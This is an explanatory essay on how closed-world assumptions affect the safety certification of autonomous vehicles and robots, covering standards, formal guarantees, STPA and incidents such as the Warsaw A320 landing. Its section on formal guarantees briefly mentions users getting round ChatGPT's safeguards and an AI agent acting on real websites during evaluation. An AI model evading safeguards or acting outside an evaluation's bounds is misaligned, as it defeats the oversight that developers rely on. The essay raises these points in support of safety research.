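# Closed-World and Open-World Assumptions in the Safety Certification of Autonomous Systems

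## What safety certification assumes about the world

Safety certification is a judgement that an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, is safe enough for a stated use. The judgement usually rests on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for that use in a stated environment. The evidence for this argument comes from proofs, simulations, tests and operating records. Engineers decide what to prove and test based on a list of things they expect to matter, such as other vehicles, pedestrians, rain or a failed sensor. The road, hospital ward or computer network where the system operates may contain things that are not on the list.

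Computer scientists met the question of what to conclude about unlisted things in the 1970s, when they were designing databases.

### Closed and open worlds

In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published in book form in 1978), Reiter asked how a program should answer when its database holds no relevant entry. In one of his examples, a traveller asks whether Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, and the airline's list of flights has no such entry. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not on the list is false, so the answer is no. The open-world assumption treats unlisted flights as unknown, so the flight may exist.

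The formal version is short. Write DB for the facts in the database and P(c) for any basic statement, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". The closed-world assumption adds the negation of every basic statement that DB cannot prove, and the program answers from the enlarged set:

DB ∪ { not P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }

Reiter's second example shows how much the closed-world and open-world answers can differ. A school has four teachers, a, b, c and d. The record shows that a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The closed-world answer to "Who does not teach B?" is c and d. The open-world answer is an empty list, because the record contains no statement that anyone does not teach B.

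Reiter adopted the closed-world assumption because negative facts so outnumber positive ones that nobody could write them all down. But the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", a presumption he thought most applications warranted. It clearly holds for an airline, which decides which flights exist, but nobody has that control over what may turn up on a road.

Reiter also found that the closed-world assumption can contradict what the database already contains. If a database contains only the statement "P(a) or P(b)", neither P(a) nor P(b) can be proved, so the closed-world rule adds "not P(a)" and "not P(b)", which makes the database inconsistent. For example, when two sensors disagree, an engineer may know that one of them is faulty but not which one. The rule would then add that neither is faulty. Reiter proved that a consistent database stays consistent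 under the rule if it consists only of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one positive part. "One of these two sensors is faulty" is not a Horn clause because it has two positive parts, "a is faulty" and "b is faulty".

### Other uses of the phrase

In machine learning, "closed world" usually refers to data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term for the developer's assumption that training, test and run-time data are independent draws from one distribution. Using a vision model at night when it was trained on daytime images violates this assumption. This can happen even when the engineers' list of hazards is complete and includes night operation.

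Safety engineers make a different assumption, that their list of hazards is complete enough for release. This assumption can fail even when the data have not changed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of the yellow tape that emergency crews string around a scene. A perception system may correctly classify the tape as flimsy plastic that poses no collision threat, but miss that it means "keep out". A robotaxi has dragged such tape, along with downed power lines, down a street. More images of tape would not have helped if nobody had required the car to stop for it.

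Image classifiers make a closed-world assumption close to Reiter's original sense. In *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich explained that they are usually trained as if the world contained only a fixed number of kinds of object, say a thousand. The classifier then gives a new kind of object one of the thousand familiar labels. Dietterich called this the open category problem.

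The three senses need separate evidence. Showing that operating data match the training data provides no evidence that the hazard list is complete, and a thorough hazard list is no evidence that a model will perform well on unfamiliar data.

### Hazards, domains and interactions

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers designed the system. It covers more than the system has learned. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, even though the detector may have been trained on too few pictures of that sign to recognise it.

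A latent interaction is a dependence between things in the world, or between parts of the system, that the model omits or the sensors do not show. In 2023 a line of robotaxis stopped in San Francisco. According to the account that Koopman and Widen cite, the cars had lost communications because a concert, which did not involve the street where they stopped, had overloaded the mobile phone network. Someone modelling traffic on that street would have had no obvious reason to include the concert. The introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives an example from inside the vehicle. The parking brake engages while the automated driving function is active, though each function may be working as designed.

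An emergent effect is behaviour that arises when parts act together and that nobody would predict from the parts alone. For example, a robotaxi lowers its own risk of a crash by stopping when it cannot handle a situation, but several stopped in one street can hold up a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxi interference of various kinds, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. None of the incidents definitively harmed anyone, but they took up responders' time and attention.

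### Chance, ignorance and missing variables

Engineers describe all of this as uncertainty, a word that covers three different conditions.

Randomness remains even when the engineer knows everything relevant about a process. For example, some radar pulses produce no return. If one pulse in twenty fails, and failures are independent, three in a row fail once in 8,000 times, and the design can allow for that. The engineer may also be uncertain about a known variable, such as how much heavy rain weakens the radar, and measurement will narrow the range of possible values. A variable missing from the model has no estimated range for measurement to narrow, and the margins of error don't account for it.

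Koopman and Widen regard missing variables as a basic difficulty for machine learning, which struggles to recognise safety-relevant features of the world that its training did not capture. If the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

Some invented figures show why ordinary testing does not expose the problem. Let x stand for the conditions that the test team records and z for the one it does not, here the colour of clothing. The rate at which the detector misses pedestrians is an average over z:

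P(miss | x) = Σ P(miss | x, z) · P(z | x), summed over the values of z

Suppose the detector misses one in ten pedestrians who wear yellow and one in 1,000 of the rest, and that one in 1,000 test pedestrians wears yellow. The team will measure a miss rate of about 0.0011. Beside roadworks, where perhaps half the people wear yellow, the rate is about 0.05, or 46 times as high, even though no part has broken and every condition the team records is the same. Ten times as much testing with the same mix of pedestrians would only make the estimate of 0.0011 more precise. Measurement starts to help once someone thinks to record clothing colour.

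In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) follow earlier work by Burton and Herd in sorting uncertainty by whether it arises in the environment, in the system's observations of it, or in the system itself. A missing variable can arise in any of the three. Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce the resulting risk but never remove it, because some uncertainty about an open world always remains. They add that much of the difficulty has little to do with AI. Hand-written software that drives on public roads faces the same unlisted events.

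### What the standards take as known at release

The standards ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 dominate the discussion for road vehicles. The first two come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the third comes from UL Standards & Engagement. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, compared the standards' definitions.

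| Standard | What counts as safe | Dangers in scope | What developers must know before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No unreasonable risk of injury to people | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | The hazards that malfunctions can cause; the intended behaviour itself counts as safe |
| ISO 21448 | The same, for a wider set of causes | Gaps in the specification; limits of sensors and algorithms | Enough of the possible scenarios to make the remaining risk reasonable |
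| UL 4600 | Acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, as its safety case defines it | Any source of loss, including damage to property and the environment | Enough to expect acceptable risk, with room for substantial doubt |

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, and its vocabulary part, *Road vehicles* (2018), limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". That assumption can be wrong. Koopman and Widen discuss a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour because its developers had programmed it to, and the regulator required a recall. They write that, in practice, manufacturers treat each hazard separately and presume a vehicle safe once series production begins. The standard does not explicitly require manufacturers to add up the vehicle's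 total risk. A defect that appears later then counts as a failure of development or manufacturing.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It traces these hazards to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of the technology that stay harmless until a triggering condition leads to hazardous behaviour. Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and test and redesign the system until the remaining risk is reasonable.

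Koopman and Widen doubt that the search for hazards can always get far enough before release. They worry about a heavy tail, meaning a large number of hazards that are each very rare. Ten thousand hazards that each turn up once in a hundred million miles would together produce one encounter every ten thousand miles on average. A test of ten million miles would still miss about nine in ten of them. The 2022 edition of the ISO standard partly answers this concern by adding a clause on monitoring vehicles in operation. Koopman and Widen acknowledge the clause but reply that the standard still presumes reasonable risk on the first day. Their objection seems right, but how much it matters depends on how heavy the tail is, which a developer cannot determine from the hazards already found.

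UL 4600 makes the weaker assumption about the world. It assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, and it lets a developer release the vehicle while substantial doubt remains, provided that safety performance indicators are in place. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim in the safety case, and a breach of its threshold shows that the claim is false. The drawback of this flexibility is that whoever writes the safety case also decides what "safe" means in it. The standard's long lists of prompts push the writer to consider unusual conditions, but they cover only the conditions its drafters thought of.

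Two of the three standards are being revised. The published edition of ISO 26262 is still the second, from 2018, but a twelve-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026. ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, from June 2022, and the revision, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was only a working draft in July 2026. UL 4600 is in its third edition, which was still the latest on sale in June 2026. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that this edition added driverless trucks.

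A fourth document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements for them, and guidance on managing datasets, testing, and monitoring in operation. It also applies to systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to tune its performance. It leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level work under the other standards. Nolte and colleagues see a gap here, because developers have to trace AI requirements back to vehicle-level safety without specific guidance on how to do it. If the vehicle-level analysis misses a hazard, the AI requirements will not cover it.

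### Limits without a driver to keep them

UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, where the argument covers a given application in a given environment. Someone then has to keep the system inside that environment. Koopman and Widen point out that engineers have often left this to a human operator, such as a pilot, who is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. A driverless car has to do this itself by default.

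The car has to refuse a trip that would leave its ODD and respond acceptably when conditions change around it, such as when heavy rain falls on a day forecast to be sunny. Stopping safely is complex, but Koopman and Widen think it is harder for the car to recognise that it has passed a limit. Designers can set thresholds for conditions they foresaw, such as rain, but the car has no threshold for a variable missing from the model.

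Human supervision does not fully solve the problem either. US regulators investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, over a pattern of collisions with emergency vehicles that included at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. Koopman and Widen trace the pattern to a system that did not enforce its own operational design domain (ODD), combined with weak checks on whether the driver was watching the road. The eventual recall did not concern one reproducible defect.

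They propose to drop the phrase about a given environment from the definition of a safety case, so that the argument has to cover what happens when the vehicle is outside that environment. Hodge and colleagues instead treat safety claims as conditional on the ODD, with no guarantee that can be assumed outside it. The two positions are compatible if the safety case makes two claims. The claim about normal driving can stay conditional on the ODD, but the claim that the car will notice when it has left the ODD and respond acceptably cannot, because it has to hold when the car is outside the ODD.

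Even a standard safe response depends on assumptions about the world. In 2023 another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Pulling over is a standard safe response, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The software had in effect treated a person it was no longer tracking as absent, which is the closed-world assumption in Reiter's sense.

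## Write down what the guarantee depends on

Suppose the developers of the robotaxi that dragged the pedestrian had proved beforehand that it always pulls over and stops within a set time. They would have had a guarantee, which is a statement about a system's behaviour derived from a model by proof, computation or statistics. But the manoeuvre would still have been safe only if nobody was under the car. Such a condition is called an assumption, and it must be true of the real system and its surroundings for the guarantee to apply. Once engineers write an assumption down, other people can check it, dispute it and notice when it stops being true.

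### From the model to the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out how a result about a model becomes a fact about a machine. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, as in a car or a drone. Their schema fits on one line:

(m, d ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies" and the arrow means "implies". The example in the right-hand column is an invented shuttle bus that brakes from 30 km/h.

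| Symbol | Meaning | Shuttle bus |
|---|---|---|
| m | The model | Braking distance = v² / (2μg), where v is speed, μ is tyre grip and g is gravity |
| d | Data and other material from the design stage | Results of brake tests on asphalt |
| w | The real system | The shuttle in service |
| e | The conditions it meets in operation | Today's road surface, weather and traffic |
| u | The combination (w, e, m, d) | This shuttle today, with that model and those tests |
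| Ĝ | The abstract guarantee, a property of m and d | The modelled shuttle brakes to a halt within 10 metres |
| A | The assumption, which is true or false of u | Tyre grip is at least 0.36 wherever the shuttle drives |
| G | The operational guarantee, a claim about w and e that observation could refute | The real shuttle brakes to a halt within 10 metres |

(Li and colleagues write x where the table has d.) The figure of 0.36 comes from the model. At 30 km/h, the formula gives a braking distance of 10 metres when grip is about 0.35, so the guarantee needs slightly more grip than that. On ice, where grip may be 0.1, it gives about 35 metres. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to the shuttle on ice.

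Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but A must also be sufficient for the arrow to hold. Suppose the shuttle's engineers list tyre grip and forget gradient. On a steep descent, the shuttle can need more than 10 metres to stop even when grip is 0.36. The guarantee is then false even though every assumption on the list is true. Anyone who relies on such a list makes the closed-world assumption that it is complete.

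### What researchers leave unstated

Li and colleagues also surveyed what researchers assume. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (methods that check and correct a system while it operates). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and tagged each by subject. An assumption could have several tags, so the shares below are out of 637 tags.

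| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| The model, including any neural networks | 53.8% |
| The environment, people, faults and outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physics, actuators, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, and it usually depends on detecting obstacles. Yet assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees about performance or feasibility. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. They cite a paper by Yang and Ozay as an exception. Its safety proof requires that at most k of any m consecutive measurements be missing, which an engineer can check by counting.

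Few papers stated assumptions about neural networks either, even though many of the systems contained such networks. Most papers treated a network as one more smooth function in the model. If a guarantee based on such a model fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible. Many safety guarantees also held only when the system started from particular states, so a reader could mistake a local result for a general one.

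Uncertainty often appeared as a fixed bound, with no indication of how likely the real value was to exceed it. Li and colleagues recommend a statement with two probabilities:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs [ guarantee holds ] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the statement means that if the developers repeated their data collection many times, at least 95% of the data sets would yield a guarantee that holds on at least 99% of runs. Here δ accounts for the chance of collecting an unrepresentative data set, and α accounts for the chance that the guarantee fails on a given run. Both figures depend on the data and the runs coming from the distributions that the developers assumed.

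The survey is better evidence of what researchers write than of what engineers check. Its tag for the choice of mathematical model accounted for 35.5% of all tags, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may include some assumptions about sensing. Page limits may explain other omissions. The survey also excluded research on interaction between people and machines, which may be why assumptions about human behaviour were so scarce.

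### Software that met its specification

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, had arrived at a similar structure from the study of software requirements. A requirement, in their sense, is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world. Domain knowledge is what is true of the world whatever the machine does. Zave writes that, when it comes to requirements, the environment is "the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the test that a finished set of descriptions must pass:

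domain knowledge, specification ⊢ requirement

The sign ⊢ means that the requirement follows by deduction from the two descriptions, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson gives the example of a lift. A sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software stops the motor when the sensor turns on, the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. But if wear lets the car coast 10 inches, it halts 1.75 inches above the floor, even though the software still meets its specification.

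In this scheme, an omission is a domain statement that is too general. "The car coasts 8 inches" leaves out wear, so it is false for a worn lift, even though the deduction from it is valid. Jackson did not expect engineers to eliminate such errors. He wrote that a general claim about the world outside the computer can have endless exceptions, because endless considerations may affect it.

A fatal landing at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows the same structure in a certified aircraft. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 approached in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, flying about 20 knots faster than its normal approach speed because other crews had reported sudden changes of wind. An A320 slows down on the runway using wheel brakes, reverse thrust from its engines, and spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report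 on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both shock absorbers to compress. The wheel brakes depended on a separate wheel-speed condition.

The pilot had banked the aircraft against the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The flight recorder registered the left gear touching down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reverse thrust stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes began working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

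The requirement was, roughly, that the spoilers and reverse thrust work once the aircraft has landed. To deduce this from the specification, an engineer needs a domain statement such as "when an aircraft has landed, both shock absorbers have compressed". That statement was false for nine seconds, unless "landed" means having both gears firmly down, in which case the requirement did not cover what the pilots needed. Jackson warns about everyday terms like "landed", whose borderline cases nobody has settled. The locking logic also made a closed-world inference by treating the aircraft as airborne when the signals did not establish that it was on the ground.

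The lock was only part of the cause. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and actions, and found that they could still have abandoned the landing. It also found that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual had affected what the crew did, and recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw* describes a later causal analysis by Höhl and Ladkin, which identified fundamental factors that the official report had mentioned but not listed among the causes.

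### When the model lacks a variable

The A320 measured the relevant quantities but combined them with a rule that did not fit the landing. A model may also lack a relevant quantity.

Let x be the state that the model tracks, z a variable it omits, and F the set of pairs (x, z) that are hazardous. Engineers prove that x always stays inside a set S. The proof puts no limit on z, which can take any value in some set Z. If the system can reach every state in S, the proof gives safety only if

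(S × Z) ∩ F = ∅

In words, no pair (x, z) may lie in F if x is in S and z can occur. Engineers who leave z out have in effect checked one ordinary value, z₀, and shown only that (S × {z₀}) ∩ F is empty. They have assumed, without writing it down, that z = z₀. The guarantee could also fail if z pushes x out of S.

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot checks only that its arm stays clear of the pitcher.

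An example with invented distances shows how the check fails. The arm and lamp start 30 cm from the pitcher, and the rule requires at least 10 cm of clearance. The cord has 15 cm of slack, and the pitcher will fall if the cord drags it more than 8 cm towards the edge. The robot plans to move the lamp 25 cm in that direction, directly away from the pitcher.

Let x be the distance the lamp has moved and let z be "free" or "caught". The model puts the clearance at 30 + x, which rises from 30 to 55 cm, so x stays in S throughout. If the cord has caught, the first 15 cm of movement takes up the slack and the rest drags the pitcher. The pitcher falls once x exceeds 15 + 8 = 23 cm:

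F = { (x, caught) : x > 23 }

The planned end point, (25, caught), lies in F. A stricter clearance rule would not help, because the lamp is moving away from the pitcher the whole time. Limiting the movement to 15 cm would be safe for both values of z, but it would leave the lamp short of where its owner wants it. If the robot has a way to check the cord, it could lift the limit after establishing that the cord is free.

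Tsai and colleagues propose a paired test. Testers keep the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same and change only z, which here is whether the lamp's cord can pull the pitcher. Any difference in the outcome then comes from z. The test is easy to run, but someone must first recognize that the cord could matter.

The lamp is a thought experiment, but Tsai and colleagues also cite a physical test with the same structure. Under a controller that did not model the liquid, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. A developer who measured only stopping time would have preferred the controller that spilled the water. In another experiment they cite, a four-legged robot inferred safety rules from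 camera images and then enforced them. Its remaining failures in 30 trials came from misunderstanding the situation or drawing a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. These are small experiments on single robots, but in both, the failures came from how the system represented its situation.

### The case for formal guarantees

A proof can cover every state and input that a model allows, including combinations that no tester would try. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a research programme on this advantage. It argues that AI systems in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that experiments alone cannot show that a system meets them. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within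 a day of its release. A determined adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

They also point to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. This is stronger evidence for the value of theory in general than for the value of proof.

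Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model may leave out detail, but it should include every potential effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under each of them. For the lamp, the verifier would have to prove safety both with the cord free and with it caught, which leads to the 15 cm limit.

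Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, and they give three replies.

The guarantee can allow for errors in the model, but someone has to estimate how likely they are. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. A team that has never considered cords would estimate ε from trials in which the cord happened to be free, and its estimate would be too low for a cluttered house.

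Their next reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less persuasive for side effects, because a system must predict whatever its plan depends on but can ignore much of what the plan damages. For example, a robot could move lamps reliably for years without any representation of pitchers.

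The last reply is the strongest. Every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this to road testing as well. A million safe miles supports a claim about future miles only if conditions stay similar, but human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. Testers also assume that whatever the system does will stay inside the test, but an AI agent with a live internet connection could act on real websites while its developers evaluate it.

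However, the reply does not cover omissions. A world model makes explicit only what its builders include, and their belief that nothing else matters stays implicit unless they write that down too. Better physics would not fill the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics needs facts about the starting conditions, and where the cord runs is one of those facts. They also concede that engineers may be unable to write accurate models by hand for systems that deal with people or whole economies. Developers would then have to use machine learning, and many of its methods are prone to being confidently wrong in new situations. The proposal is therefore most convincing where engineers can control the environment or allow for a generous range of possible states. In a home or on a public street, a proof is still worth having, but much of the safety case depends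 on the assumptions listed with it.

### A form for recording assumptions

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, show how to write such a list with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. One of their statements is that pushes on the barrier and entries to the zoo alternate, starting with a push. Two pushes in a row would prove it false. They do not know what the turnstile does if its lock and unlock signals arrive out of order, so they leave that out, and can add it later without contradicting the description.

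A usable record includes an assumption, an observation that would falsify it, and the person or team who would see that observation. The entries below are examples with invented thresholds.

| Statement | What would falsify it | Who watches it |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre grip is at least 0.36 on every road the shuttle uses | Hard braking in which the measured grip is lower | Fleet operations, from brake logs |
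| Both shock absorbers compress within one second of the first main wheel touching the runway | A landing with a longer gap | The airline's flight-data analysts |
| At most two of any ten consecutive camera frames go missing | Ten consecutive frames with three missing | The perception team, from an on-board counter |
| Nothing connects the lamp to another object | Another object moves when the lamp does | The robot's supervisor, from motion alerts |
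| No condition outside this list decides whether the system is safe | Harm or a near miss while every other entry held | The owner of the safety case |

The last entry is the closed-world assumption. Nobody can confirm it, and evidence against it may appear only after something has gone wrong. It belongs on the list so that someone is responsible for checking, after each incident, whether the other entries explain what happened.

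Each entry should also name the guarantee that depends on the assumption, so that whoever monitors the assumption knows what no longer holds when it fails. For robots, Tsai and colleagues would also list who may change or bypass a protection and which safe recovery remains possible.

A reader can spot some faults in a list of assumptions without knowing the machine. Li and colleagues excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey because no observation could contradict them, and a safety case should exclude them too. Another fault is dealing almost entirely with the model and hardly at all with sensors and people, which is the pattern they found in the literature.

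Requirements worded as facts are harder to spot. "The driver watches the road" may describe what drivers do or what the designers need them to do, so Jackson and Zave keep the two kinds of statement in separate documents. If the designers need drivers to watch the road, something in the system has to make sure they do, and the list should not treat it as given.

An entry may also describe the world as it was before the machine was in use. Jackson asks for a description of the environment as it will be once the machine is operating, and he warns that traffic patterns and human habits are hard to predict. If an assumption about how closely other drivers follow a robotaxi is based on traffic recorded before robotaxis existed, it needs a date and a plan to measure again.

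## Search for interactions the model leaves out

A list of assumptions covers only what somebody thought to write down, so engineers also have to search for unlisted dependences. Engineers traditionally look for hazards by dividing a system into parts, working out how each part could fail, and combining the results. This method misses accidents in which every part does what its designers required.

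### Accidents without a broken part

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions under which the traditional approach works. Each part must operate independently and behave the same way alone as it does in the whole system. The system must have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and analysts must be able to study the interactions two at a time. Older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems that depend heavily on software often don't.

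One of their examples comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the parked cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks. The devices and the ferries had both worked as designed, so a failure analysis of either would have found nothing.

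Another example is the Mars Polar Lander, which was supposed to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. Leveson and Thomas suggest the reason may be that the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

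### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. A person, a program or an organisation has to keep the system within safe limits, and analysts look for ways that control could go wrong. The analysis has four steps.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury or a failed mission. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than the road-vehicle standards do, for a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to see in a long list. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint. "Aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".

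2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands going down and the feedback coming up. Each controller has a process model, which is its internal picture of the thing it controls. The diagram can include pilots, managers and regulators as well as software.

3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts look for circumstances in which it would be hazardous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.

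4. **Explain how each unsafe action could happen.** The controller may have failed physically, followed a flawed rule, obeyed a bad instruction from another controller, or acted on a wrong process model. Analysts also consider safe commands that the equipment carries out badly or not at all.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) identifies the unsafe action in the lander crash as shutting down the engines while the spacecraft was in the air. The process model wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground because the feedback included a touchdown signal caused by vibration as the legs unfolded. An analyst who works backwards from the unsafe action has a reason to ask what besides landing could produce a touchdown signal, even if every sensor is working properly.

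Leveson and Thomas describe the categories in step 3 as provably complete, because a command cannot be unsafe in any other way. The proof does not cover the circumstances that make a command unsafe. Someone still has to think of "while the legs are unfolding", and the method does not generate a full list of such circumstances. The control structure also leaves out most purely physical relationships, such as how close two objects are or how a fire spreads. For the household robot with the lamp, it would show the commands to the arm and the images from the camera, but probably not the cord.

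According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison made up to 2018, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many others, in less time and for less money. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is encouraging, but the summary comes from the method's developers, who refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. Comparing methods also cannot show how many hazards all of them missed.

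### The four classes of scenario in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, organises the search by sorting driving scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car handles it, and tests confirm this | Area 2: developers must fix it or reduce the risk |
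| Unknown | Area 4: harmless, though nobody has examined it | Area 3: the target of the search |

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) connect these areas to the standard's clauses. Developers first look for triggering conditions (clause 7). They change the system to reduce any risk that is too high (clause 8) and plan how to test the result (clause 9). They then test the known scenarios (clause 10) and explore the unknown ones, for example with randomised simulations (clause 11). A newly discovered hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1.

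Design changes, like discovery, can shrink area 3. For example, a lower speed limit can make a whole group of scenarios harmless, including some that nobody has thought of. A design change can also enlarge area 3 by creating hazards in situations that the old version handled well. The classes therefore describe one version of the system and may be out of date after the next software release.

Developers can use STPA together with the ISO procedure. They draw candidate triggering conditions from the unsafe control actions and their explanations, then use simulations or road tests to find which ones cause hazardous behavior. The three cases below show which interactions this combination can reveal and which ones analysts still have to think of themselves.

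### One rule against another: the school-bus recall

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the driving software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on too early. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

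The software already had a feature to keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, then changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

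The logic is easier to see in a simplified form. Let S mean that a school bus has stopped with its lights flashing, and let I mean that the software judges the car to be in a priority vehicle's way. If I takes precedence over S, the chance of driving past a stopped bus for this reason is

P(drive on | S) = P(I | S)

Before the August release, P(I | S) was apparently close to zero, so the order of precedence made no practical difference. The new prediction method raised P(I | S), although nobody had changed the rule about school buses. The remedy changed the order of precedence so that clearing the way no longer outranks staying stopped. This is better than adjusting the predictions until P(I | S) is low again, because it does not depend on how the next release makes predictions.

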